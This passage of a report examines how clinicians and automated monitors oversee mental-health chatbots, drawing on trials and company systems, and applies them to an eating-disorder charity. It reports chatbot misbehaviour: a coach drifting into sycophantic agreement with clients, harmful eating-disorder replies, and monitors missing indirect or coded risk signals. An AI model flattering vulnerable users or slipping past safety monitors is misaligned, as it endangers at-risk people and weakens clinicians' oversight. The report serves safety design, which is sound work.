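- someone seemed to be in immediate danger of harming themselves or others;
- the conversation with AMIE caused the patient significant distress;
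- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

Afterwards, the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered concerns and corrected any mistakes. The team first tried this with ten patients, then paused recruiting while it read every transcript and checked that the supervision worked.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Supervisors spoke to patients about their chats with AMIE three times, once to ask more about symptoms and rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

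This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. Even if none of them needs stopping, the true rate of conversations that do could be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk. Clinic staff had already decided they didn't need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Patients knew a doctor was watching, so they may have behaved more cautiously than they would alone.

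Despite this careful screening, two patients turned out during the chat to have a different problem from the one on their booking, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The team removed both from the study.

The study also suggests that backup reviewers may not read the conversation in time. The clinicians who saw the patients returned 60 surveys, and in 16 (27%) they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. The files did not go straight into the clinic's record system, so staff had to email them. A safety plan that relied on these clinicians to catch whatever the live supervisor missed would have failed for about a quarter of those visits.

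Assigning a doctor to each conversation is too demanding for a service with 10,000 conversations a week. Brodeur and colleagues describe it as resource-intensive and suggest it could serve as a gold standard for safety oversight. It therefore makes most sense as a way to learn how a new chatbot behaves before the service moves to less intensive oversight.

### Reading everything after sending: Therabot

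Therabot is the most relevant example for the charity because its trial included people at high risk of eating disorders. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) used social media advertisements to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 of them to have access to Therabot, with daily reminders to use it for four weeks and optional use for another four. The other 104 were on a waiting list and, according to Psychiatric News (2025), received the chatbot after eight weeks.

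Therabot generated its replies and sent them without prior approval. If it detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Clinicians also supervised all the replies. The scoping review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* calls this the most rigorous human involvement it found. Most of the other studies in that review reported no human monitoring while people used their chatbots.

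Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group for all three conditions. In the eating-disorder group, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*.

Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as giving medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so the rate is roughly:

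106 users × 260 messages = 27,560 messages

28 staff actions ÷ 27,560 messages = about 1 action per 1,000 messages

The average may cover only the 95% of people who used the chatbot, but this would barely change the result. Corrections alone came to about one for every 2,100 messages.

One action per 1,000 messages amounted to 28 actions among Therabot's 106 users, or about one for every four people, although some may have needed several. The charity's conversations might contain ten user messages each, or 100,000 a week in total. At Therabot's rate, the charity's staff would have to act about 100 times a week. The true number could be higher or lower, because Therabot's users had three different conditions, whereas nearly all of the charity's users worry about eating.

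The 15 safety concerns arose mostly because of how unwell the users were, and even a perfect chatbot would have users who become suicidal. The 13 corrections were for the chatbot's faults, so an updated model might reduce them without reducing the need for someone to answer emergencies.

Michael Heinz, who led the study with Nicholas Jacobson, says the team had to be ready to intervene, possibly right away. He says generative AI is both appealing and dangerous because "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back".

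### What a waiting list cannot show about supervision

The trial compared people who had a supervised chatbot with people who had no chatbot, so it can suggest that Therabot and clinician supervision together helped, but it cannot separate their effects. Without supervision, the 13 faulty replies might have led to disaster or done no harm. Some users may also have felt better because a member of staff contacted them, or because they knew that staff were overseeing the study.

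To measure what the supervision added, researchers would have to give everyone the same chatbot and vary the oversight. For example, clinicians could read every message from one group and only the flagged conversations from another. Serious harm is rare, so the trial would need far more than 210 people to detect a difference in injuries. It would be easier to compare how many serious errors clinicians found in each group and how quickly they responded.

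The trial also doesn't show whether a charity could safely use Therabot with less supervision. Its good results came from a service in which clinicians supervised everything, and removing the clinicians would create a different service.

### Mo's 15-minute rule

Alan, a health insurer based in Paris, set a deadline for reading messages. Its members can write to doctors through an app, and in 2024 the company added a chatbot called Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how the doctors supervise the chatbot.

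Mo first restates the patient's concern and asks whether they want to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If the patient chooses Mo, it replies immediately. A general practitioner must rate each of its messages within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. The lowest rating hides the message from the patient and requires the doctor to take over. The doctor can also stop Mo at any time, after which it cannot rejoin the conversation. At the end, the doctor reads the whole exchange, assesses it and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

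In a three-week trial, Alan offered Mo to a random half of eligible patients. The doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They rated 95% of the 298 completed conversations as good or excellent and none as dangerous overall, although one contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm.

A fifteen-minute limit for reviewing each message is quick for a doctor, but a whole consultation could finish before the doctor had to read Mo's first reply. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, so about eleven more exchanges could fit into that time, and Mo sent only about four messages in an average conversation. The doctor could hide a message later, but the patient would already have read it.

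The final check-in does a lot to make up for this. If a patient gets bad advice about a rash, the doctor can usually still reach them that evening and correct it in person. A later correction works less well for a calorie target, and it may come too late for someone who has mentioned suicide.

Alan recognised part of this problem and kept Mo away from such users. Software excluded 41% of conversations because they concerned insurance or administration, or showed signs of mental distress, so the results come from patients with ordinary medical questions. Alan also funded the study, and its own doctors graded each conversation once.

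A charity that copied Mo's rule would need to set a much shorter deadline for dangerous topics or hold those replies until someone had approved them. It could let the chatbot explain what cognitive behavioural therapy is and have a person read the reply within the hour. A mention of fainting would still trigger the charity's fixed wording and an alert.

### Why a careful reader misses errors

Therabot's 13 corrections and Mo's three hidden messages are the faults that somebody noticed and acted on. The number of faults that actually occurred depends on how good the readers were:

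Actual faults = faults found ÷ share of faults that readers catch

A low count of corrections could mean that a chatbot is safe or that the people checking its messages are inattentive. If Therabot's staff caught 90% of its inappropriate replies, there were about 14 in total. If they caught half, there were 26, and if they caught a quarter, there were 52.

A lack of alerts is just as ambiguous. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a small trial of group therapy for students in which therapists could monitor a chatbot's exchanges and would be alerted to harmful content. No alerts went off. Perhaps the chatbot wrote nothing harmful, but the result doesn't show whether the alerts would have worked if it had. The therapists' access to the conversations also doesn't show that they read them.

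Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. In later experiments, people searching images also missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rare.

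A good chatbot creates both conditions, because the reviewer spends hours reading and almost never finds anything to correct. At Therabot's rate of correction, a person who read 200 replies per shift would find one that needed correcting about every ten shifts. Reading a conversation is more varied than watching a dial, so the decline in attention may be slower, but there is little reason to think clinicians are immune to it.

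Even a fresh and attentive reviewer may also trust the machine too much, a problem called automation bias. *A Conceptual Framework for Applying Ethical Principles of AI to Medical Practice* suggests that heavy workloads may lead doctors to follow automated decisions uncritically. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, the researcher Bitterman calls a human in the loop "an essential safety step" but not a complete solution. She warns that as clinicians rely more on language models, they could miss errors that harm patients. These expert warnings don't measure how often this happens.

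In the g-AMIE study, by contrast, doctors edited the drafts heavily and sometimes made good ones worse. An organisation that praises staff for making edits, in order to stop them trusting drafts too much, could encourage them to change too much instead.

Omissions are probably the hardest faults for a clinician to notice. A clinician can spot a calorie target in a reply, but may not notice that a warm, accurate reply lacks a question about whether the user has fainted. Most of the faulty replies from the Japanese chatbot for parents had left something out.

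### Keeping reviewers alert

The charity can test its reviewers by adding invented conversations with known errors to their queue and recording how many they catch. Airport security services similarly add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Biro and colleagues used planted errors in a 2025 simulation in which primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The charity could copy that design, using errors that reflect the hazards of its own service.

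The tests make faults less rare, which should help reviewers stay attentive, and they provide the catch rate missing from the formula above. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors (80%) and find eight real errors in the same month, the best estimate is that there were ten real errors. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 tests, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If reviewers caught 80% of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

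The planted faults have to resemble real ones. If they all contain obvious calorie targets, the score will be a poor measure of whether reviewers notice a missing referral. A specialist and former patients should write the faults, and should include conversations in which every reply looks acceptable but the food rules become stricter from one reply to the next. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. The software must keep planted replies from ever reaching a real user, even if the reviewer approves them.

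**Reading periods should be short.** Mackworth's results suggest changing tasks after about half an hour. A support worker could alternate reading with phoning users or updating records. Mackworth studied a much duller task, so the charity should treat half an hour as a starting point and check whether workers catch fewer of its planted errors later in the shift. It should also not reward workers for how many messages they read.

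A review form should ask specific questions, because a button marked "approve" lets a reviewer finish without making any particular judgement. Alan's doctors had to judge Mo's advice, questions and accuracy separately at the end of each conversation. Scoring the questions is especially useful because it prompts the doctor to think about what Mo failed to ask. Alan did not compare this form with a simple approval button, so the study cannot show how many extra errors the form caught.

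The charity's own form might ask:

- What did the user need, and did they mention anything urgent?
- Does the reply contain a number for food, weight or exercise?
- Does it praise restriction or accept one of the user's food rules?
- What should the chatbot have asked or recommended, but didn't?
- Would the reply still be safe if this user were severely restricting?

The reviewer could answer the first question before the software shows the chatbot's reply. They would then have their own idea of a good answer and be less likely to adopt the chatbot's. This takes longer, and a tired reviewer can tick all five boxes without thinking, so the charity would still need the planted errors to find out whether the form helps.

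**Some conversations should have a second reader.** If two people read the same conversations independently, they can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 serious errors, the second finds ten, and eight appear on both lists. The first reader caught eight of the second reader's ten, which suggests that the first reader catches about 80% of errors. If 12 is 80% of the total, there are about 15 errors. Together the readers found 14, so by this estimate they both missed about one. The real number is likely to be higher, because errors that are hard for one reader to spot are often hard for the other.

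**Reviewers need training for this particular job.** Alan gave all the doctors who supervised Mo specific training, while Google gave its reviewing doctors only general instructions. The two studies differ too much to show whether training caused the better results at Alan. But a clinician who is good at treating patients may never have practised looking for faults in fluent text. The charity can use its planted errors for training by explaining each one soon after the reviewer has judged it.

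### When checking everything is worth it

Some providers, including the American therapy company Grow Therapy, argue against having clinicians review every message. The evidence from Alan and Google supports such review most clearly as a stage in a launch. Alan first offered Mo only to its own employees, then to a small share of members under specially selected doctors, and finally to half of its members. Each stage lasted until the service met set standards for safety and stability. The charity could begin with 50 users, have clinicians read every conversation the same day, and admit more people only when reviewers were catching most planted errors and finding few real ones.

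Clinician approval before sending should continue longer for the few messages that a user may act on for weeks and can safely wait for, such as a summary of what to tell their doctor. The clinician should see the user's earlier conversations as well as the draft, so she can spot whether the user's rules about food have become stricter over time.

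## Automatic flagging with people behind it

Once the eating-disorder charity's chatbot has 2,000 users, its clinicians cannot read all 10,000 conversations a week. Software can check every message and alert a person only when something looks wrong. Often this software is a second language model that works separately from the one writing the replies. People are "on the loop", meaning they answer alerts, read a selection of conversations afterwards, and adjust the software when it flags too much or too little.

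This saves a great deal of reading, but if the software overlooks a dangerous conversation, the staff may never see it.

### Grow Therapy's system

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, has published a full account of such a system in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026). The company's "AI coach" is a chatbot that clients use between therapy appointments. Clients had 352,649 conversations with it in about ten months.

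The first safeguard is the coach's instructions, which psychologists wrote to limit it to reflection and practising skills. It must refer clients to their therapist for diagnosis, medication, trauma work or a crisis. The company tests each new version on simulated conversations before release. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more of a prescribed medicine than they should. Other tests check that the system doesn't flag harmless remarks.

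During a real conversation, each message goes to two models at once. One writes the coach's reply, and the other checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the system asks whether the client is safe and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off.

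Another model then scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Clinicians read a selection, starting with the safety alerts. They also read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of unflagged ones, which can reveal problems the software missed.

### What Grow Therapy's reviewers found

Human reviewers found poor quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as poor as in those it had not. The scores therefore help clinicians decide what to read first, but they don't show how many poor conversations go unread. Suppose the software flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, and 20% of the flagged ones are poor, compared with 5% of the rest. Reviewers who read every flagged conversation would find 100 poor ones and miss 475 among the other 9,500. Scult and colleagues report only the ratio,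 so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with the real figures.

The clinicians also found that the software was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis lines and interrupting their conversations unnecessarily, two faults it had not corrected by itself. The company changed the threshold and reports fewer false alarms with no loss of detection, but gives no numbers.

The other fault was that the coach increasingly took clients' side when they described conflicts with other people, instead of helping them consider their own part. The system carried a lot of earlier conversation forward, so the client's view of events built up over many turns. After the company shortened the coach's memory, the coach scored better on resisting this kind of agreement.

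Copying that repair could cause a problem for the charity. Shortening the chatbot's memory may make it less likely to adopt a user's food rules, but a monitor needs a longer history to detect those rules getting stricter. The charity could give the chatbot a short memory and let the monitor read the user's full history.

Three of the five people who wrote the paper work for Grow Therapy, another advises the company, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. The paper explains how the system works but doesn't establish how safe it is, because it gives no response times and no count of missed emergencies. Grow Therapy also has an advantage over the charity because its clients already have a therapist who can receive the alert.

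### How many flags would the charity get?

Besides a monitor's sensitivity (the share of dangerous conversations it flags) and specificity (the share of safe ones it leaves alone), staff need to know what share of the flags are correct, which researchers call the positive predictive value. This depends on how common danger is:

Real flags = dangerous conversations × sensitivity

False alarms = safe conversations × (1 − specificity)

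Share of flags that are correct = real flags ÷ (real flags + false alarms)

Suppose that 50 of the charity's 10,000 weekly conversations are dangerous, and that its monitor has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

50 × 0.90 = 45 real flags

9,950 × 0.05 = about 497 false alarms

45 ÷ 542 = about 8% of flags correct

About eleven of every twelve flags would therefore be false, even with 95% specificity. The table compares this monitor with two others, on the assumption that a staff member spends six minutes on each flag.

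| Monitor | Real flags | False alarms | All flags | Flags that are correct | Dangerous conversations missed | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 45 | About 497 | About 542 | 8% | 5 | 54 hours |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 45 | About 100 | About 145 | 31% | 5 | 14.5 hours |
| 98% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 49 | 995 | 1,044 | 5% | 1 | 104 hours |

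Raising specificity from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the false alarms and saves nearly 40 hours of work a week, but the monitor still misses five dangerous conversations. Those five are among more than 9,800 unflagged ones, so a small random sample would probably contain none of them.

The monitor with 95% specificity would send a flag every 19 minutes, day and night. A duty clinician who has dismissed eleven false alarms may expect the next flag to be false too, so too many flags can bring back the inattention this design is meant to avoid.

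The charity can't reach 99% specificity just by making the same monitor stricter about what it flags, because it would probably miss more dangerous messages. A common solution is to use two stages, in which a sensitive filter picks out anything suspicious and a more careful model checks what the filter found. But the system then catches a dangerous message only if both stages flag it. If each stage catches 95% of the dangerous messages it receives, the two together catch about 90%.

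### How real monitors perform

Cerebral, an American online mental health company, used a two-stage monitor on messages that patients sent to their clinicians. It searched for words on a list, then applied a statistical model to the messages that contained them. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports the company's own test of the monitor on 102,471 messages from October 2022. About 0.55% of the messages described real crises, which is close to the rate assumed for the charity. The monitor caught 97.5% of these crises, and 66% of its flags were correct. At the same rates, the charity would get only about 74 flags a week, and about 49 of them would be real crises.

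The paper also gives a specificity of 97.0%, which appears to cover only the messages that had already passed the word filter. Daily specificity for all messages ranged from 99.4% to 99.9%. The 97.0% figure cannot apply to all messages, because real crises were so rare that only about 15% of flags would then be correct. When a company quotes a specificity, the charity should ask which conversations it covers.

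An earlier test of the same monitor is more worrying for the charity. The team included every message that patients had sent in the week before a crisis, and specificity fell to 12%, so the monitor wrongly flagged 88% of the messages that weren't crises. It could distinguish a suicidal message from a thank-you note, but barely from the other messages of someone who was becoming very unwell, and many of the charity's users write messages like those every day.

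In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations between users and Ash, a generative chatbot for mental health. The clinicians did not know which conversations a language model used for auditing had flagged. Six (1%) mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model had flagged all six and wrongly flagged another five, so its specificity was 99.2% and just over half its flags were correct. With only six real cases, however, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

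The auditing model reads conversations after they end. Ash also has a live monitor that shows a banner with crisis contacts during the conversation, but this monitor did less well. In a larger set of 20,000 conversations, the audit found 80 real cases that the live monitor had missed. The monitor did catch 456 flagged conversations, but even if all 456 were real, it would have caught only 85% of the real cases in that group.

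Ash itself gave crisis contacts in 77 of the 80 conversations, which is a good reason to build safety into the chatbot as well as the monitor. But giving a user a phone number doesn't bring a clinician into the conversation, and if the charity used a similar monitor to call its duty clinician, she would not hear about any of those 80 users.

The number of reviewers also affected the audit's settings. The auditing model read each conversation four times. In September 2025, clinicians reviewed every conversation that it had flagged at least once and the live monitor had missed. They found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of the 276 they read. For December, the team required three flags out of four, because there had been more false alarms than clinicians could keep reviewing. About half of the conversations they read under the new rule did contain suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

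The change was probably reasonable, since none of the 318 September conversations flagged only once or twice was a real case in which the user had received no crisis contacts. But the charity should run such a check before it tightens a threshold to save staff time. If the check shows the stricter setting would miss real cases, the charity needs more staff or fewer users.

Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the six people who wrote the study. The conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data, and these users may differ from those who refused. Stamatis and colleagues have not validated the audit for disordered eating.

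### Why eating-disorder risk is harder to flag

Software recognises suicidal statements most easily when they are explicit. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers and found that adding instructions about teenagers' needs cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), a model acknowledged the risk in its first reply to 85% of prompts about past self-injury, but only 27% of those about past suicidal thoughts. It did better as users disclosed more. Both studies tested replies rather than monitors, but a monitor built on a similar model has to interpret the same hints.

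A message from someone with an eating disorder may contain no alarming phrase. The ordinary question "What should I have for breakfast?" is risky when it comes from someone who wants permission to skip the meal. Wang and colleagues studied questions from an eating-disorder forum and found that models gave high-risk replies about twice as often when they had no profile of the person asking. A monitor that sees one message without the user's sign-up answers and earlier conversations also lacks that profile.

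The chatbot's answer may also be dangerous. Pucci and colleagues warn that a neutral question about healthy eating can prompt a reply that adds to "food noise", meaning intrusive and distressing thoughts about food. Grow Therapy's live monitor checks what the client writes for signs of danger, so it might not detect a calorie target in the coach's reply. The charity's monitor needs to check both sides of the conversation.

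Some evidence suggests that models handle eating disorders worse than suicide. Stamatis and colleagues gave Ash and six general-purpose models ten prompts on each subject, written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. All seven models gave harmful replies more often to the eating-disorder prompts. Ash's rates were 8.4% for eating disorders and 0.4% for suicide and self-harm, while those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were 54% and 29%. However, the eating-disorder prompts may have been harder, and a language model graded the replies.

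The monitor has to flag changes in a user's eating, such as going from skipping breakfast last month to eating once a day now. Flagging every mention of restriction would not help the charity, because most of its users restrict food or worry about it. If 3,000 of the 10,000 conversations mentioned skipping a meal, staff would have to read all 3,000.

Automatic flagging also needs to take account of any private code a user has explained. One Ash user described a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the live monitor did not react, but Ash recognised the code and gave crisis contacts. Former patients could help the charity keep a list of such codes and of the abbreviations common on pro-anorexia forums.

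The charity could therefore run several checks. A simple filter would search replies for numbers about calories, weight or exercise. A language model would read each new exchange alongside the user's history, and a slower check would compare each user's food rules from week to week. The slower check doesn't need to alert anyone at night.

### Can software judge the chatbot's replies?

Grow Therapy's system and the Ash audit both use language models as judges. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely such judges agree with clinicians on VERA-MH, an automated test of how well chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The test rates the chatbot's behaviour and does not diagnose the user or call for help.

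The team had language models play users with different levels of risk and openness in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three of six licensed clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user towards human help, was supportive and kept to its limits as an AI. A language model then applied the same scoring guide.

Agreement among the clinicians, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1. The main automatic judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. This suggests that a model with a detailed scoring guide can be about as consistent as another clinician.

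The judges were less reliable on the most serious faults. The clinicians' majority ratings included 106 of "high potential for harm", and the four models tested as judges caught 77% to 85% of these. Clinicians also disagreed at times, and in the most common kind of disagreement between two clinicians, one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other as potentially very harmful.

The chatbots almost always detected possible risk, but in about half of the clinicians' ratings they failed to ask clearly whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. The charity should look for this failure, which checking only for a crisis number would miss.

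Spring Health, an American mental health company, employed all the raters and nearly everyone who designed the study. The users were simulated, and clinicians found their way of communicating only somewhat realistic. The judge and clinicians seemed to agree more when users spoke openly about suicide than when users hinted at it, though those comparisons were small.

Bentley and colleagues tested VERA-MH only for suicide risk, and the automatic judge in Wang and colleagues' study sometimes rated eating-disorder risk lower than a specialist did. Before the charity uses an automatic judge, its specialists should write a scoring guide and independently rate a few hundred of the charity's own conversations.

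### Who responds to a flag, and how quickly

A flag protects a user only if somebody acts on it in time. At Cerebral, a crisis team received each flag through a workplace messaging app, with the patient's message and a link to their record. Specialists typically assessed a message 8 to 13 minutes after the patient sent it, compared with an average of over nine hours before the company introduced the system. Most of the 8 to 13 minutes passed before the alert appeared, and specialists usually looked at it within a minute.

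The charity should time each step separately: from the message to the alert, from the alert to a person opening it, and from opening it to contacting the user. Hiring another clinician won't help if the software takes ten minutes to send the alert.

Crisis services can respond faster. Crisis Text Line connects people who indicate a high risk of suicide with a counsellor in under a minute on average, according to its *Your Safety is Our Highest Priority*. The service has people waiting to answer, whereas Grow Therapy notifies the client's own therapist through an online portal. Scult and colleagues don't explain who responds if the therapist is asleep or with another patient.

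Someone also needs to be available to respond when the system pauses a conversation. If Grow Therapy's system pauses one on Friday night and the therapist doesn't look until Monday, the client has neither the therapist nor the coach over the weekend. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that clients could switch to a general-purpose chatbot, but they think clients understand the benefit of staying with a supervised one, citing only their own experience. The charity should keep the chat window open after an emergency flag so that the duty clinician can join the conversation.

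These are possible deadlines for the charity, which its clinical lead could adjust after a trial:

| Flag | What the chatbot does | Who responds | If the user doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide plan, fainting, chest pain or vomiting blood | Shows emergency contacts in fixed wording and keeps the chat open | The duty clinician joins within five minutes and then phones | Calls the emergency contact, then the emergency services if danger still seems likely |
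| Indirect suicidal remark, or self-harm with no sign of immediate danger | Shows crisis contacts and asks directly whether the user is safe | The duty clinician reads it within 15 minutes | Phones and messages; treats it as an emergency if earlier messages suggest a plan |
| Calorie target in a reply, or help with hiding symptoms | Blocks the reply if possible and corrects it if not | A support worker reads it the same day | Leaves a correction in the account and tries again the next day |
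| Food rules that get stricter over several weeks | Continues, but stops discussing the rules | The clinical lead reads the past month's conversations within a week | Phones, then decides whether the chatbot is still suitable |

Someone must be on duty for the first two rows whenever the chatbot is open and for a while after it closes. If it closes at 9 p.m., a user could mention chest pain at 8:58, so the duty clinician might stay until 10 p.m. to finish such cases. The night-time page should make clear that nobody will see a message before morning.

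Talkspace, an American online therapy company, gives its human therapists an email address for advice about clinical risk. Staff read the inbox only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays and do not use it for urgent matters. That is reasonable for therapists who know how to handle an emergency themselves, but sending a chatbot's alerts to an inbox like this would be dangerous.

### When nobody answers

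Even a well-staffed team can't reach everyone. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,131 people whose answers to Spring Health's questionnaires showed suicidal thoughts. Licensed staff, available day and night, tried repeatedly to reach them by phone, voicemail and email. They reached 49% within 24 hours. Among those at immediate risk, who had an intention, a plan or recent suicidal behaviour, they reached 71%.

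If the charity reached users behind its 45 real flags a week at the same rate as Spring Health reached people at immediate risk, it would still fail to reach about 13 of them within a day. It might do better because a chatbot user is online when the flag appears, but some people will close the page as soon as a clinician joins. Women at Spring Health also had 19% lower odds of being reached than men, which is a concern because the charity's users would probably be mostly women.

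An estimated 17.0% of the people Spring Health reached reported suicidal thoughts again during the next six months, compared with 22.6% of those it did not reach. The people it reached also started treatment sooner. These results are encouraging, but the company did not randomly choose whom to call, and people who answer the phone may already be more willing to accept help. The analysis adjusted for some differences, such as optimism about treatment, but could not account for them all. Everyone who wrote the study was affiliated with Spring Health.

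The charity needs a written rule for unanswered calls so that clinicians don't each have to make one up at night. Modern Health, which offers human coaching, tells its coaches they do not need to do anything more after a client ignores two attempts at contact. This is acceptable only because a central team directly contacts anyone who has reported a safety risk. At the charity, the duty clinician should record every attempt and hand over unresolved cases by name at the end of a shift.

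### Consent and privacy

An anonymous user who stops typing is almost impossible to help, so the charity has to collect contact details before it needs them. UW Behavioral Health Institute's *Crisis Management and Risk Assessment* (2024), a training course on remote care, recommends starting every appointment by asking where the patient is and how to reach them, since people in a panic may be unable to explain where they are. The clinician also asks who else is nearby, and asks for an emergency contact and permission to call that person.

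The charity can ask for most of this at sign-up, but a home address won't help if the user is at university. The chatbot should check the user's current location when a conversation becomes worrying.

Choosing an emergency contact can be difficult for someone with an eating disorder. A 19-year-old may give her mother's number because they live together, even though she is hiding her illness from her mother. The charity should ask what it may tell the contact, and explain when it might call without asking again. Talkspace's *How do I communicate with my client's emergency contacts?* tells its human therapists to share only the minimum information needed for immediate safety. The duty clinician could tell the mother, "We're worried about Anna's safety. Can you check on her now?" without mentioning vomiting.

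Talkspace has made confusing promises about oversight of its own chatbot, Tee, a generative chatbot for adults that costs $19.99 a month. When Tee launched in June 2026, Talkspace (2026) promised "real-time oversight by licensed clinicians" and immediate intervention by a therapist if needed. But Talkspace's product page, *A private place to talk about anything, at any time*, states that "there is no real-time human monitoring of your conversations".

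The statements may be compatible if "oversight" means that clinicians are available to answer alerts. Talkspace's *Does Tee Offer Emergency or Crisis Help?* describes a self-harm questionnaire that users answer before they start. A user who may be in crisis can then lose access and see emergency contacts instead. During a conversation, software checks for signs of severe risk. If it finds any, it may lock the chat, alert a supervising clinician and refer the user to crisis care. The page gives no response time and no assurance that the clinician will contact the user.

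Jon Cohen, Talkspace's chief executive, said the therapists overseeing Tee can direct someone to an emergency room or send police to check on them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*. The company says it trained Tee on scenarios involving eating-disorder risk. The pages that describe these safeguards don't give the sensitivity of Tee's monitor, so users can't tell from them how often it would miss someone at risk.

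Under Talkspace's *What Is Informed Consent?*, users must accept before starting that clinicians supervise the service, that Talkspace may record and analyse their conversations, and that they will provide an emergency contact as needed. Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026) adds that, where the law allows, the company may disclose information without permission to protect a user who expresses thoughts of self-harm. Yet the product page invites people to share their "secret thoughts", so someone who reads only that page could be shocked by a call from a clinician.

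The charity could avoid this with a short notice on the first screen: "Software checks every message. If you may be in danger, a clinician can read this chat and contact you. Staff also read some other chats to check that the service is safe." The notice should also include the hours when a clinician is on duty and the circumstances in which the charity would involve a relative or the police.

### Does monitoring change what people disclose?

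Telling users that professionals may read their chats could make them more guarded. Pucci and colleagues point out that people who fear judgement may find a chatbot less threatening than a health professional, and such a notice could take away that sense of safety. Someone who wants to avoid hospital may stop mentioning fainting, and the monitor would then produce fewer flags even though the danger was the same.

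No study seems to have tested whether users tell a health chatbot less when they know that clinicians may read the conversation. The closest evidence comes from a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California, in which people answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed that a computer ran the interviewer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and showed more sadness than those who believed that a person controlled it. But a hidden person controlling an interview is different from a clinician who may read a chat after an alert, and the participants were not selected for having an eating disorder.

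Some users may instead disclose more because they want a person to notice. The charity could test the effect of its notice without deceiving anyone by randomly showing new users one of two accurate versions, one beginning with privacy and the other with the help a clinician can offer, and comparing how many disclose fainting, purging or suicidal thoughts. It could also ask users in an anonymous survey what they had left out. If many were hiding symptoms because they feared the police, the charity would need to change how it responds to flags, since a more sensitive monitor cannot detect symptoms that users leave out.

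## Overseeing general-purpose chatbots

The eating-disorder charity knows its users' ages, has their phone numbers and can ask about their health before the first conversation. OpenAI has little of this information when someone asks ChatGPT how to skip dinner without anyone noticing. That person may have given a false age or not logged in at all, and no clinician has agreed to look after them. OpenAI can change how the chatbot replies, have its staff read conversations that its software flags, or alert a relative or friend whom the user has linked to the account.

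### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI built ChatGPT's safeguards mainly around suicide and self-harm. It has since added eating disorders, but mostly for teenagers. These are the main measures it has described:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Who gets involved | Eating disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer replies and crisis lines | Everyone | Clinicians help to design and test the replies | Named among the default protections for teenagers |
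| Routing to another model | Users who show signs of acute distress | Nobody | Not specified |
| Alerts to parents | Teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's | Trained reviewers, then the parent | Covered since the launch of ChatGPT for Teens |
| Trusted Contact | Adults who choose someone | Trained reviewers, then that person | Not covered |

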